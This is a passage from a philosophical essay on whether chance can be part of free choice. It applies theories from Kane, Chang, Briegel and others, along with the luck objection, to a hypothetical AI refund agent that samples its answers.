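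Libertarians also have to explain what indeterminism adds. An otherwise identical Elena in a deterministic world would have the same reasons, and they would cause the same decision. Franklin and Ekstrom answer that only the undetermined Elena could have done otherwise. That will persuade someone who already accepts van Inwagen's argument about the prisoner, but not a compatibilist. (Two-stage models avoid putting chance in the decision itself by confining it to earlier deliberation.)

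### Trying to do both

Robert Kane adds effort to the event-causal picture. He doesn't require every free choice to be undetermined. He thinks a person can be responsible for a choice that her character determines, as long as some of her earlier undetermined choices helped to form that character. Kane calls these choices self-forming.

Suppose Alice believes she ought to tell the truth but would gain by lying. In Kane's account, she makes an effort to resist the temptation, and the outcome is undetermined because the strength of that effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may lack an exact position and momentum. Kane first used this indeterminacy to block the comparison between worlds, arguing that if an effort has no exact strength, no counterpart in another world can make exactly the same effort. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji replied that the luck objection works just as well if the two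 efforts are as similar as possible.

Kane also answers that people can be responsible for succeeding at what they try to do, even when success was uncertain. If a man hits a glass tabletop to shatter it and it breaks, he may be responsible for breaking it even though nothing determined that it would break. This explains how Alice could be responsible for telling the truth, but not how she could be responsible for lying, since she was trying to resist that temptation. Kane therefore proposed that in such conflicts people make two efforts at once. Alice tries both to choose the truth and to choose the lie, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

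It seems irrational to try to make two choices that the agent knows are incompatible. A deeper problem is that Alice's efforts can make her choice free only if the efforts themselves are free, just as the man is responsible for breaking the table partly because he was free to hit it or not. Kane traces people's responsibility for their efforts to character they formed through earlier free choices, but a person's first self-forming choice has no earlier free choices behind it. As the Stanford entry concludes, Kane's indeterminate efforts don't appear to answer the luck objection any better than the simpler theory does.

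### The agent as a cause

Agent-causal libertarians hold that the person herself causes her free decisions. They think a person is a lasting thing, or substance, and that her causing a decision doesn't consist in her desires or any other events causing it. Most philosophers would agree that she causes her decisions in a loose sense, as the sun causes sunburn, but they think that events or states in the person or the sun do the causing.

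Timothy O'Connor holds that in a free decision an agent causes her own intention, and that her earlier reasons don't cause her to do so. In his view, she acts on a desire if she already had it and causes an intention to act so as to satisfy it. Critics object that it's unclear how an earlier desire could explain a decision if it had no causal influence on it. When lightning starts a fire in dry brush, they point out, the dryness helps to explain why the flash caused a fire because the dryness had some causal influence.

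Randolph Clarke avoids this problem by holding that reasons and the agent cause a decision together. Suppose Leo is deciding whether to lie. His reasons for honesty may cause him to tell the truth, and his reasons for lying may cause him to lie, but neither decision will happen unless Leo himself causes it.

Van Inwagen thinks agent causation makes no difference. In a later version of the replay argument, he imagines that a woman called Marie agent-causes the crucial event in her brain in 30% of the replays but not in the rest. Mele's comparison also applies, because Leo and a counterpart with the same past could agent-cause different decisions. Defenders answer that the difference lies in how Leo and his counterpart exercise their control, so it isn't luck. This answer is consistent, but it works only if agent-causing a decision amounts to controlling it, and proponents of the luck objection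 question whether it does.

Some philosophers make agent causation less mysterious by arguing that all substances cause things in this basic way, including electrons and oak trees. An electron could then be an undetermined source of what it does, so free action must require something more. The Stanford entry suggests that this may be purpose. If so, treating a computer as a substance with causal powers would not settle whether its refusal was an action, because the refusal would also have to serve the computer's own purpose.

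### Rerunning a model is not replaying it

Suppose the retailer's engineers send the kettle request to the refund agent 1,000 times, with a new seed each time. If the agent's decision is the first token it writes, and the probability of "refuse" is 26.9%, they should see about 269 refusals, and usually between 240 and 300. The results would look like those of Alice's replays, but a rerun with a new seed isn't a replay in van Inwagen's sense.

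A true replay would restore the seed and everything else that affects the computation, such as the other requests in the batch. If the generator is pseudorandom and no undetermined hardware fault occurs, an agent that refused the first time would refuse in every replay.

The reruns are more like asking a thousand women the same question after each has had a slightly different morning. The ratio of their answers may stabilize, but this wouldn't show that any of them could have answered differently with the same past.

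| What stays the same | Random numbers | Expected refusals in 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| The request and settings, but not the seed | Pseudorandom | About 269 |
| The complete state just before the answer | Pseudorandom | 1,000 or none |
| The complete state after a quantum number has gone into storage | Quantum | 1,000 or none |
| The complete state before the quantum measurement | Quantum | About 269, on orthodox quantum mechanics |

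The luck objection therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary seeded run. Given the same laws and exactly the same past, including the seed, the agent could not have approved the refund instead. When runs differ, the earlier difference in seed explains why. If van Inwagen's argument about the prisoner is sound, the agent lacks free will because its output was determined. A compatibilist would ask instead whether the refusal came from the agent's own goals and reasons, which an arbitrary seed doesn't help establish.

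A quantum generator comes much closer to Alice's case, because its replays would really differ if the measurement happens after the moment to which God returns the universe. Buchak's objection doesn't help here, because the computed scores and the generator's construction give a refusal a definite probability. So anyone who calls the quantum-driven refusal free must deny, as Franklin and Balaguer do, that a definite probability rules out freedom.

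The comparison with people is still imperfect, because event-causal theories place the uncertainty in how a person's reasons lead to her decision, while the refund agent's uncertainty comes from a separate device that acts only after the network has computed the probabilities. That makes the device more like the machine with Shabo's lamps than like Clara's deliberation. But unlike the device in Clara's brain, it doesn't scramble the earlier processing or make the options equally likely. If the crack in the kettle raised the probability of approval from 40% to 73.1%, it still influenced the decision, even though the quantum device's number determined which token the agent wrote.

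## Can randomness be a working part of choice?

A random draw affects the outcome differently depending on whether it comes before or after an agent has weighed its options. In *Indeterminist Free Will*, McCall and Lowe use this difference to defend undetermined choice against the replay argument, specifying more precisely where in decision-making the indeterminism occurs.

Chance can enter at three points. It can affect which options or facts the refund agent considers, such as whether it takes the crack in the kettle into account. It can affect which option the agent selects, as when a random draw decides between "approve" and "refuse". Or it can affect only how the agent carries out a refund it has already decided on.

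### Chance in generating options

In a two-stage model of free will, the freedom comes from a first stage, in which chance helps produce the options, and the will comes from a second, in which the agent chooses among them without further chance. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) traces the idea to the philosopher and psychologist William James.

In "On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want" (1978), Daniel Dennett described a model in which a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind, the person rejects those that seem irrelevant, and her reasoning from the rest produces the decision. Calude and colleagues explain that Dennett called the model Valerian after Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and one to choose. Alfred Mele has offered libertarians a similar model, in which chance affects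 which of a person's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, but not what she concludes from them.

Suppose a human clerk handles the kettle request, and chance determines whether she remembers that the courier damaged several parcels that week. If she remembers, she believes the customer and approves the refund; otherwise, she applies the return period and refuses. The luck objection still applies to the difference between these decisions, since it depends on whether she happened to remember the damaged parcels. But either decision follows from what she had in mind and cared about, which is a strong reason to call it hers. She also has some control over the first stage, since she can make the outcome depend less on her memory by looking through the week's complaints before deciding.

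It's less clear what the indeterminism contributes. Sanchis quotes a version by the computer scientist John McCarthy that involves no chance. One part of the system computes the possible actions and their consequences, and another picks the most preferable. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a related point against Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defend libertarian free will. On their own account, it points out, an agent has control only if something constrains the small-scale indeterminism, and an open future doesn't make her more responsible than she would be under determinism.

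This seems right about two-stage models, where control comes from the second stage. Chance is useful in the first stage because it can bring up an option that a fixed search order would reach too late or never. A pseudorandom generator could do that just as well.

Sanchis raises a different objection, that a chess program fits the two-stage model perfectly and so ought to have free will, since it generates possible moves, evaluates them and plays the best. Anyone who finds that absurd can conclude that two stages aren't enough for free will. But the move could still be the program's action, since that is a weaker claim than saying the program has free will.

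### Chance in selecting an option

When chance picks among options that the agent has already evaluated, no later stage can correct the result. Calude and colleagues still argue that randomness is compatible with free choice, even though they require the agent to have full control over which option it takes. They imagine an agent with two options and a random generator that outputs 0 or 1, and distinguish four ways the agent could use the generator.

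| Case | What the agent does with the generator | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs it and ignores the result | The agent |
| 1 | Looks at the result, then decides whether to follow it | The agent |
| 2 | Uses one result to determine whether a second result will settle the matter | The agent or the generator, depending on the first result |
| 3 | Does whatever the result says | The generator |

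In cases 0 and 1 the agent keeps the final say, so consulting the generator is no different from asking a friend or checking Wikipedia. In cases 2 and 3 the agent may give up the final say. Calude and colleagues argue that giving it up threatens freedom whether or not the generator is random. A clerk who always follows a coin toss is no less free than one who always follows a colleague's instructions. They don't offer a general rule for when someone who hands over a decision remains free.

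The comparison is convincing for a generator that somebody decides to consult. The luck objection, however, concerns chance within the deciding itself, where nobody has decided to consult anything. Calude and colleagues reply that "true randomness" is an empty concept, because every sequence of 0s and 1s contains some correlations. But that concerns randomness in the product sense, while the luck objection is about how a choice comes about. (An earlier version of the argument, Calude and Poznanović (2014), in *Free Will and Randomness*, relied on an even stronger premise, that there are no random events in nature.)

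Calude and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't try to show that free choice is possible, and that they show at most that randomness wouldn't prevent it if it were.

Sanchis puts chance in the selecting position on purpose. On his definition, an agent has free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another choice at random. His example is an agent that has to travel no more than ten kilometres:

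1. A predictable module chooses the transport from the weather. The agent drives if it rains, cycles if the sky is grey but dry, and walks if the weather is fine.
2. A switch either leaves this choice alone or starts a random module. What triggers the switch may be partly or completely unknown to the agent. Sanchis calls these triggers "influences" and suggests that they could represent an intuition or a change of mood.
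3. If the switch starts the random module, it picks among driving, cycling, walking and an "empty choice", which here means staying put.

If the switch fires on 10% of fine days and the four options are equally likely, the agent will do something other than walk on 7.5% of fine days. Nothing about the weather, the distance or the agent's purpose explains why it stays at home on one of those days and drives on another.

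Sanchis himself gives the best reason to doubt that this adds agency. He rejects a design with only the random module because it would behave erratically. He also rejects a design that puts the random module first, because unknown influences would then control whether the agent behaved coherently. But in his own design, unknown influences control whether the agent stops behaving coherently, which seems no better. The agent would have more control if the switch responded to signs that its first choice was a mistake. But such a switch ought to lead the agent to reconsider its options rather than pick one at random.

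The random module therefore adds only variation. Sanchis thinks humans are the only living beings with free will in his sense, but accepts that an artificial agent would also have it if it ran the same three steps. A programmer could add those steps to the refund agent in an afternoon, and the agent would then fail to reply to some customers with cracked kettles.

### A random walk through memory

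Projective simulation is a more ambitious design, because its random draws depend on what the agent has learned. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) describes a learning agent whose memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered perceptions and actions. A perception activates a clip, which activates another at random, and so on until a clip triggers an action.

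They illustrate the design with a simple game. An attacker disappears at one door and will reappear at the next door to the left or right. Before each move it shows an arrow, whose meaning the defender doesn't know. The simplest defender works as follows:

1. The defender sees a left arrow, which activates the clip for "left arrow".
2. This clip activates either "move left" or "move right". The probability of each is the weight of its connection divided by the total weight. Both weights start at 1, so each move has a probability of 50%.
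3. The defender makes the move. If it blocks the attacker, the connection it used gains 1 in weight.

After one successful move to the left, the weights are 2 and 1, and the probability of moving left at the next left arrow is 2/3. After eight successes it is 9/10. An optional setting makes the defender forget by pulling all weights back towards 1. In simulations averaged over 1,000 agents, defenders with this setting never blocked as reliably as those without it, but they adapted faster when the arrows swapped meanings after 250 rounds.

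In this version chance selects the action. Briegel and De las Cuevas also describe a defender that can "reflect", which treats each draw as a proposal. The defender remembers whether the proposed move earned a reward the last time it made that move in response to the same arrow. If it did, the defender makes the move. If not, the defender goes back to the arrow and draws again, up to a fixed number of draws, and must act on the last one regardless. If each draw has probability *p* of proposing the rewarded move, then with up to *R* draws the defender makes that move with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*R*</sup>. With *p* at 2/3 and three draws, this is 96.3%. The draws are as random as before, but the defender now screens them using remembered rewards, as in a two-stage model.

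More advanced versions also create new clips by varying or combining old ones. The agent can then act on episodes it never experienced, so chance helps generate its options as well.

Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, argues that such an agent has a primitive kind of freedom. He concedes that adding random numbers to an ordinary program doesn't make it free, since "random action is not the same as free action". The agent would just be controlled by a random program instead of a deterministic one. But he argues that randomness has a function in projective simulation, where it varies behaviour that has worked before, whereas random changes to an ordinary logic circuit may stop it from working. Briegel adds that quantum physics guarantees a supply of genuine randomness.

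The point about function is a good one, because the weights record the defender's own successes, so its moves depend on a state that represents its situation and what has paid off in it. The randomness also helps the defender learn. Under the game's learning rule, a defender that always moved left when the weights were equal would never find out how to answer a right arrow. But it could learn the same thing by trying each move in turn or by using pseudorandom draws, because the rule doesn't depend on where the numbers come from. Whatever agency the defender has comes from its memory and screening, which work on the variation that the draws provide.

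The defender's agency is also more limited than the word "projective" suggests. *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013) notes that the agent has no explicit model that predicts the next state or reward. Instead, it replays and recombines past episodes.

Müller and Briegel (2018), in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, make the stronger claim that deliberation of this kind can exemplify free agency in an undetermined world. The luck objection can be restated for it using a hypothetical refund agent built this way. From "cracked kettle", the walk goes to "damaged in the post" with a probability of 60% and to "late returns" with a probability of 40%. The first leads to approval 90% of the time and the second 20%. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives an approval rate of 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models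 via Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses projective simulation to analyse quantum learning systems, and likewise multiplies step probabilities to get the probability of a path.

So the whole walk has a definite probability, just as a single draw would, and van Inwagen's replay argument still applies to it. Breaking one chance event into several does help with attribution, though, because each step, unlike the toss of a coin weighted to give 62% heads, links the customer's request to something the agent has learned about requests.

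### Fruit flies and the value of being unpredictable

Animals also vary their behaviour when nothing around them changes. Biologists often treat this variation as noise in the nervous system. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tested that assumption on fruit flies.

They glued each fly to a small hook and measured its attempts to turn while it flew on the spot for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies flew in a plain white drum that gave them no cues. Flies in two comparison groups of 13 could rotate the drum by trying to turn. One group saw a single black stripe, and the other saw an evenly dashed pattern. The flies turned in short bursts, and the researchers analysed the intervals between them.

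If simple noise had produced the bursts at a steady average rate, the intervals between them would have looked like those between clicks of a Geiger counter. The flies' intervals differed significantly from that pattern in all three groups, with too many long pauses. A noise process whose rate also varied at random gave a similar mixture of short and long intervals. But shuffling the order of the flies' intervals destroyed a structure in the data, while shuffling the simulated intervals made no significant difference. So earlier intervals influenced later ones in the flies. Nonlinear models, in which a small difference can have a disproportionate effect, forecast the turning from earlier parts of the record better than linear ones did.

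Maye and colleagues conclude that a largely deterministic process in the fly's brain initiates the turns, with some noise added. They call the behaviour indeterministic, but their evidence is only that it is unpredictable, and deterministic processes can be unpredictable too. They haven't identified the process. Their computer model of the process, built from three connected nonlinear generators, could produce either fly-like turning or the nonlinear pattern in the forecasts, but not both with the same settings.

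The study is good evidence that the variation isn't only random disturbance, but weaker evidence that the turns are the fly's actions. An unstable circuit could produce patterned turns without any state that represents the fly's goals or surroundings. Such turns would still be noise under the definition used for the refund agent.

Maye and colleagues suggest that flies evolved to control how unpredictable they are. A male house fly can follow a female's turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds, so a female that turned predictably would be easy to catch. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because nothing chased the flies.

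People can be unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins a pound from the second if the coins match and loses a pound to her if they differ. If the second player shows heads 60% of the time, the first can show heads every time and gain 20p a round on average. The second player is safe only if she shows each side half the time with no pattern her opponent can detect. Game theorists call a plan that assigns probabilities to options a mixed strategy.

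The retailer has a similar problem with false claims. Suppose a cheat gains £20 from a false claim if nobody checks it and loses £80 if somebody does. If the clerk asks for a photograph of the damage in one claim out of five, chosen at random, the cheat gains £20 four times for every £80 he loses, so he breaks even on average. If the clerk checks slightly more often, he loses money on average. But if the clerk checked every fifth claim, a cheat who noticed the pattern could send his claims in between.

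The clerk might roll a die to decide whom to check. She has a good reason to follow the die, since being predictable could undermine her checks, as it would not in an ordinary tie. She has no reason to pick this customer rather than the next, but asking him for a photograph is still her action, because she meant to ask whomever the die picked. This is Calude and colleagues' case 3, and it's the strongest example of an agent using chance to select an option while remaining in control. She decided to randomise, set the odds to suit her purpose, and can stop when randomising no longer serves it.

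### Chance in carrying out a decision

Chance can also interfere after someone has decided. Suppose the clerk approves a refund of £23 but her finger slips and she types £32. The approval is her action, and so is the typing, but the extra £9 is an accident. Chance at this point reduces her control over whether she succeeds, but not over what she tries to do.

Randomness can also affect when someone acts. Brain activity builds up gradually before people make an unprompted movement. Researchers call this build-up the readiness potential and have usually interpreted it as the last stage of planning the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed a different explanation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. They modelled a task in which people had to move at some point over several seconds, without a cue.

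In their model, the level of activity changes through a weak constant push, a leak that grows with the level, and random fluctuations. The movement starts when the level reaches a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the push adds 1 unit a second, half of the current level leaks away each second, and the threshold is 3. Without fluctuations the level would settle at 2, so the person will move only when random fluctuations raise it to 3. The fluctuations therefore largely determine when the person moves.

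This would also explain the gradual build-up. Researchers find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. In the model, each recording ends with the level climbing to the threshold, so the average rises smoothly even if no plan was forming.

If an unexpected interruption calls for a quick response, the model predicts that people should be fastest when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold. Fast responses should therefore follow a slow drift that began well before the interruption, although nobody could have been preparing for it. The planning explanation doesn't obviously predict this. Schurger and colleagues found the drift in a second experiment that recorded electrical activity from the scalp.

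The participants had already agreed to make the movement, and the task didn't specify when, so the result doesn't suggest that noise determines what people do. If they moved because they intended to, and noise determined only when, the movement was still theirs.

Later work suggests that the brain may also regulate this noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues compared self-initiated actions with actions triggered by an outside signal. Brain activity came to vary less from trial to trial before both kinds of action, but the drop was larger before self-initiated ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the extra assumption that its random input shrinks before a self-initiated action. This assumption refines the 2012 model and leaves less of the timing to chance.

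### Where sampling fits

When the refund agent samples its final answer, chance determines which answer is selected. The closest parallel is the simplest defender in Briegel and De las Cuevas's game, which also makes one draw from learned weights and acts on the result. Both do better than Sanchis's random module because they choose options with more support more often. But no later step checks whether the draw of 0.80 led to a sensible answer.

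The software could instead have the agent write several drafts and then judge them, which moves most of the chance to the first position. If the agent writes three independent drafts, each with a 26.9% probability of refusing, and the judge picks any available approval, the customer gets a refusal only when all three drafts refuse, which happens 1.9% of the time. The customer gets a refusal 60.9% of the time if the judge instead picks any available refusal. The difference comes entirely from the judge's standard, since the drafts are equally random in both cases.

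How much control this adds depends on the standard the judge applies. A judge that checks each draft against the order record and the policy brings the outcome closer to the agent's purpose, while one that always picks the shortest draft controls only the length. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdict, the selection itself is partly random.

Sampling can also affect how the agent carries out a decision it has already made. Once it has written "approve", later draws may determine whether it apologises for the delay, which hardly matters. But an unlucky draw could make it write £32 instead of £23, an error like the clerk's slip.

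None of this is deliberate randomising by the agent. The clerk rolls a die because she wants to be unpredictable, but the refund agent's software makes a draw at every step because engineers set it up that way. If the agent recognised that cheats could exploit a fixed pattern, and called a random number tool to choose which claims to check, its position would be much closer to the clerk's. (Whether a language model can randomise well without such a tool is a separate question for experiments.)

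Written reasoning makes it harder to see where randomness enters a decision. Suppose the agent writes a sentence of reasons before deciding, and sampling leads it to mention the crack in 72.4% of runs and only the late date in the rest. If it mentions the crack, it approves 99% of the time. If it mentions only the date, it approves 5% of the time. Overall it approves 73.1% of requests, the same rate as if it made a single draw without writing reasons. When the agent writes reasons, chance mostly determines which fact it mentions, and that fact nearly settles the decision, whereas in a single draw chance settles the decision directly. To tell the two designs apart, the engineers would have to measure how the probability of "approve" changes after each sentence the agent writes, because the approval rates are the same.

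## Is breaking a tie at random a choice?

A hungry ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so if it needs a reason before it can move, it will starve. The story is named after the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but the problem is older. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) describes an earlier version by the Persian thinker al-Ghazali, in which a man has to take one of two equally tempting dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must be able to tell apart two things that are alike. Leibniz thought that perceptions too small to notice always incline us toward one option, so nobody decides without a prevailing reason.

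Champagne thinks Leibniz invented these influences to save his theory. But even if something always breaks the tie, it need not be a reason. A glint of light on the left-hand can of soup may cause a shopper to take that can, even though she doesn't care about glints.

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking". People choose when their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent between the options, as with a row of identical soup cans. Sunstein says in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing* that people may pick even in the voting booth. *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from tossing a coin. A shopper who has agreed to follow the coin has a reason to take the left-hand can once the coin lands heads, but a shopper who picks never has a reason to take one can over another.

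By this definition, a random tie-break isn't a choice, but it can still be an action. The shopper came for soup and takes a can on purpose, though nothing she wants explains why she takes the left one. If a machine had goals and found that two options served them equally well, its random pick could be its own action in the same way.

Sampling, however, usually doesn't break ties. When the refund agent drew 0.80, it refused the request even though "approve" had a probability of 73.1%. A shopper who picks, by contrast, takes one of the cans she likes best. Someone may also take a less preferred option to learn what it is like, and Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) note that such experiments fit the usual model of a rational decision maker. But the refund agent's refusal was an experiment only if the agent was trying to learn from it.

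### Equal or on a par

Many difficult decisions involve options that differ. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains her argument with two desserts. A diner has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, cares only about taste, and finds neither better. If the two were equal, adding whipped cream, which the diner likes, to the pie should make her prefer it to the sorbet. But she may still find neither better, in which case they weren't equal to begin with. Two identical cans of soup are equal, so a penny off one would be enough to make it the better choice.

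Champagne sees no need to separate Buridan cases from the torn decisions that some libertarians discuss, because one can adjust any two options until a person wants them equally. Chang's argument suggests that this isn't always possible. If improving one option slightly, say by adding a little cream, doesn't make the person prefer it, then the person didn't want the two equally before.

Not everyone accepts parity. Villiger's *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) lists three rival explanations of hard choices: the person doesn't know which option is better, "better" is too vague to settle the case, or the options can't be compared at all. Ignorance is unlikely to explain the dessert case, since the diner is the authority on what tastes good to her.

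*Randomization vs. Selection* shows that, whatever the explanation, someone may lose money if she keeps tossing a coin between options that aren't equal but that she can't rank. Suppose the diner has pie with cream, and somebody offers to swap it for sorbet, then to swap the sorbet for plain pie. If she tosses a fair coin over each swap, she has a one in four chance of accepting both and losing her cream for nothing. She would then pay a little to get it back, and the same swaps could be offered again. If she valued plain pie and sorbet exactly equally, she would prefer pie with cream to sorbet and refuse the first swap.

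### Creating a reason

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, retell Chang's example of a woman who could become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She has weighed everything and her reasons favour neither career. She could toss a coin, which seems a poor way to settle her life, or go through her reasons again. Chang's third possibility is to commit. The woman has a secret love of sequins, which trapeze artists wear, and by an act of will she gives it more weight than it had before and makes it her reason to join the circus.

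Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, to distinguish it from reasons that come from the world or from a person's desires. Someone can also drift, taking an option without putting herself behind it. In support of her view, *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009) points out that people sometimes go on deliberating after they are practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. They may then conclude that one is better, even though their earlier judgement was not mistaken.

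In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that the fact that two options are on a par never makes it permissible to toss a coin between them, though an outside reason such as saving time might. That seems too strict for small decisions. A couple who can't decide between two holidays do nothing wrong by tossing a coin once, and the diner's losses came from repeated tosses.

### Four ways a machine breaks a tie

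Swanepoel and Corks argue that breaking ties by creating reasons is a hallmark of agency, and that AI systems can't do it. Most of their examples are ensembles, in which several neural networks vote on how to classify something. If four networks label a photograph "dog", four "cat" and two "raccoon", the system needs a way to break the tie.

| Method | How it could settle "dog" or "cat" |
|---|---|
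| Logic | Take the animal that appeared more often in the training photographs |
| Mathematics | Average the networks' confidence in each answer, or find the known photograph most like this one |
| Arbitrary rule | Take the answer with the lowest index number in the program |
| Random draw | Give each tied network a random number and follow the highest |

Swanepoel and Corks compare these methods of breaking a tie with the choice of a manager who has two equally good candidates for a job. They say the decision matters too much to be settled by an arbitrary rule or a random draw. Instead, the manager makes one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason to hire him. Swanepoel and Corks accept that logic and mathematics resemble the way people weigh evidence, but argue that neither lets a machine turn a personal consideration into a reason.

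The photograph is a poor test of this ability, because it shows a dog or a cat regardless of what anyone commits to. The networks' tie reflects ignorance, and the logical and mathematical methods are ways of looking for more evidence. A classifier isn't defective because it never breaks a tie by commitment, since a doctor who couldn't tell whether a tumour was cancerous and committed herself to "benign" would be making a terrible mistake.

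Hiring is a better example, since two candidates can be on a par. But the rejected candidate might reasonably have preferred a coin toss to losing the job over a club the advertisement never mentioned. Creating a reason seems most fitting when people decide about their own lives, but the manager, like the refund agent, is deciding about someone else's.

Swanepoel and Corks's argument also depends on the premise that creating reasons is part of agency, which they call "perhaps a little controversial". Chang (2021) presents this idea in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* as an alternative to the orthodox view that rationality consists in recognising and responding to reasons. If the orthodox view is right, a machine could break every tie with a random number and still be a rational agent.

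### Why an optimiser finds nothing hard

Goodman argues more generally that machine-learning systems can't treat two options as on a par. Engineers train these systems with an objective function, which scores each result with a single number, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) similarly argues that if the aim is to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult to calculate but not difficult in principle. Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. For example, some definitions of fairness in hiring conflict mathematically, and Goodman thinks only people can commit to one of them.

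The way engineers train a system doesn't by itself show how the system decides. Natural selection also favoured whatever raised a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people who can't rank pie and sorbet.

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, avoids this problem by focusing on systems that decide by optimising. The planner in a self-driving car, for instance, may combine safety, comfort and progress into one weighted score and take the route that scores best. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal, a category that includes parity. The planner can't detect such a case, because either one route scores higher or the two score the same.

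Another method, Pareto optimisation, removes an option only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. That doesn't identify hard choices either. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both remain, because only the second provides cake, even though nobody would hesitate between them.

Wang argues that engineers also cannot identify a hard choice from evenly spread probabilities, because uncertainty and equally good options produce them too. If a language model assigned "approve" and "refuse" a probability of 50% each, it might represent the two outcomes as equally good, or it might just be unsure what the refund policy says.

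As a fix, Wang proposes an ensemble of reward models, each of which scores the options with slightly different but equally acceptable weights. If they all favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard, and the ensemble doesn't settle it by a vote.

Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona the reverse. Model A gives cost 55% of the weight and model B gives it 45%.

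| Lisbon's score for cost | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lisbon 6.2, Barcelona 5.8 | Lisbon 5.8, Barcelona 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 8.5 | Lisbon 6.48, Barcelona 5.8 | Lisbon 6.03, Barcelona 6.2 | Still a hard choice |
| 9 | Lisbon 6.75, Barcelona 5.8 | Lisbon 6.25, Barcelona 6.2 | The agent prefers Lisbon |

A small discount on Lisbon does not resolve the disagreement, just as the cream did not in the dessert example. A single model with equal weights would score both cities 6 at first, so any discount would break the tie. Wang leaves the question of whether the design would work in practice to engineers.

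Wang distinguishes recognising a hard choice from resolving it, which means coming to prefer one option by deliberating and changing one's own objectives. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent do this as people do, because even systems that modify their own rewards follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. But people didn't design their own capacity to learn either. If the origin of the learning rules matters, people and machines differ in whose purposes a change in preferences serves, not in whether their preferences can change.

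Chang would have a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. Wang replies that a car in traffic often can't wait, and that letting machines revise their own objectives could be dangerous. That leaves picking at random, which Wang says breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, and so partly releases the agent from accountability. This overstates what randomness does, because the agent's internal states may still determine which options are in the draw, even though the draw determines which one it takes.

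### Language models that state a reason

Goodman's argument and the one about ensembles don't cover language models, which can call a choice hard and explain why. Wang treats language models separately and doubts that they choose at all. In Wang's view, a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, and has no wish of its own for sunshine or savings. Wang says the same of language models that act, because they work in the same way. This is less convincing, because the refund agent's text moves real money, and how the agent produces that text doesn't settle whether the agent represents a goal.

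Suppose the agent may offer a customer either a partial refund today or a new kettle next week, and the two options are on a par. It writes that speed matters most because the customer has already waited two weeks, and it offers the refund. It then saves this reason in its notes and favours speed for later customers.

The refund agent's consistency looks like commitment, but it might reflect a preference the agent had all along. Villiger points out that if tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will go on playing tennis just as if she had always preferred it. Villiger also reports a common view that language models don't think and so produce only text, not reasons, although a person can adopt something in the text as a reason.

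Engineers can rerun the agent from a point before it stated its reason, which nobody can do with the tennis player. If it cites speed in all 100 runs, it probably already favoured speed. If it cites speed in 52 runs and the value of a new kettle in 48, and each copy then sticks to what it wrote, the preference formed during the run.

A recorded coin toss would produce the same pattern, so the engineers would also have to test whether the stated reason affects the agent's behaviour in other cases. If the agent cares about speed, it should favour the faster courier, and it should reconsider if the customer mentions a spare kettle. An agent that had only saved the rule "offer the money" would do neither. Wang, Villiger, and Swanepoel and Corks argue from theory and design rather than from experiments of this kind. Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is a further question.

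### Do people create reasons?

Chang admits in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that powers to create reasons by willing "seem mysterious". A simpler explanation is that people pick and then explain the pick to themselves afterwards. On this account, a passing mood tips the woman towards the circus, and she then remembers the sequins and takes them as her reason. This might feel to her exactly like committing.

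Goodman cites a study in which choosing changed infants' preferences much as it changes adults', although infants have no well-developed idea of themselves. Goodman takes this as evidence that preferences can remain unsettled until someone chooses. The study does support that claim, but it also supports the simpler explanation. Infants presumably don't commit themselves to reasons, so merely taking one thing rather than another seems to be enough to create a preference.

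Goodman also cites research in which people's preferences reversed depending on whether they chose between options or put a price on them. Those preferences seem to come partly from how the question was asked, which is not something people commit to. A new preference after a hard choice is therefore weak evidence that adults create reasons, though none of this shows that they never do.

*The Problem of Self-Creation* suggests another possibility, that someone who wants to become a different person looks up to that person and tries to become her, rather than creating her. On that account, the future trapeze artist is responding to something valuable in circus life that she only partly understands, not creating a reason.

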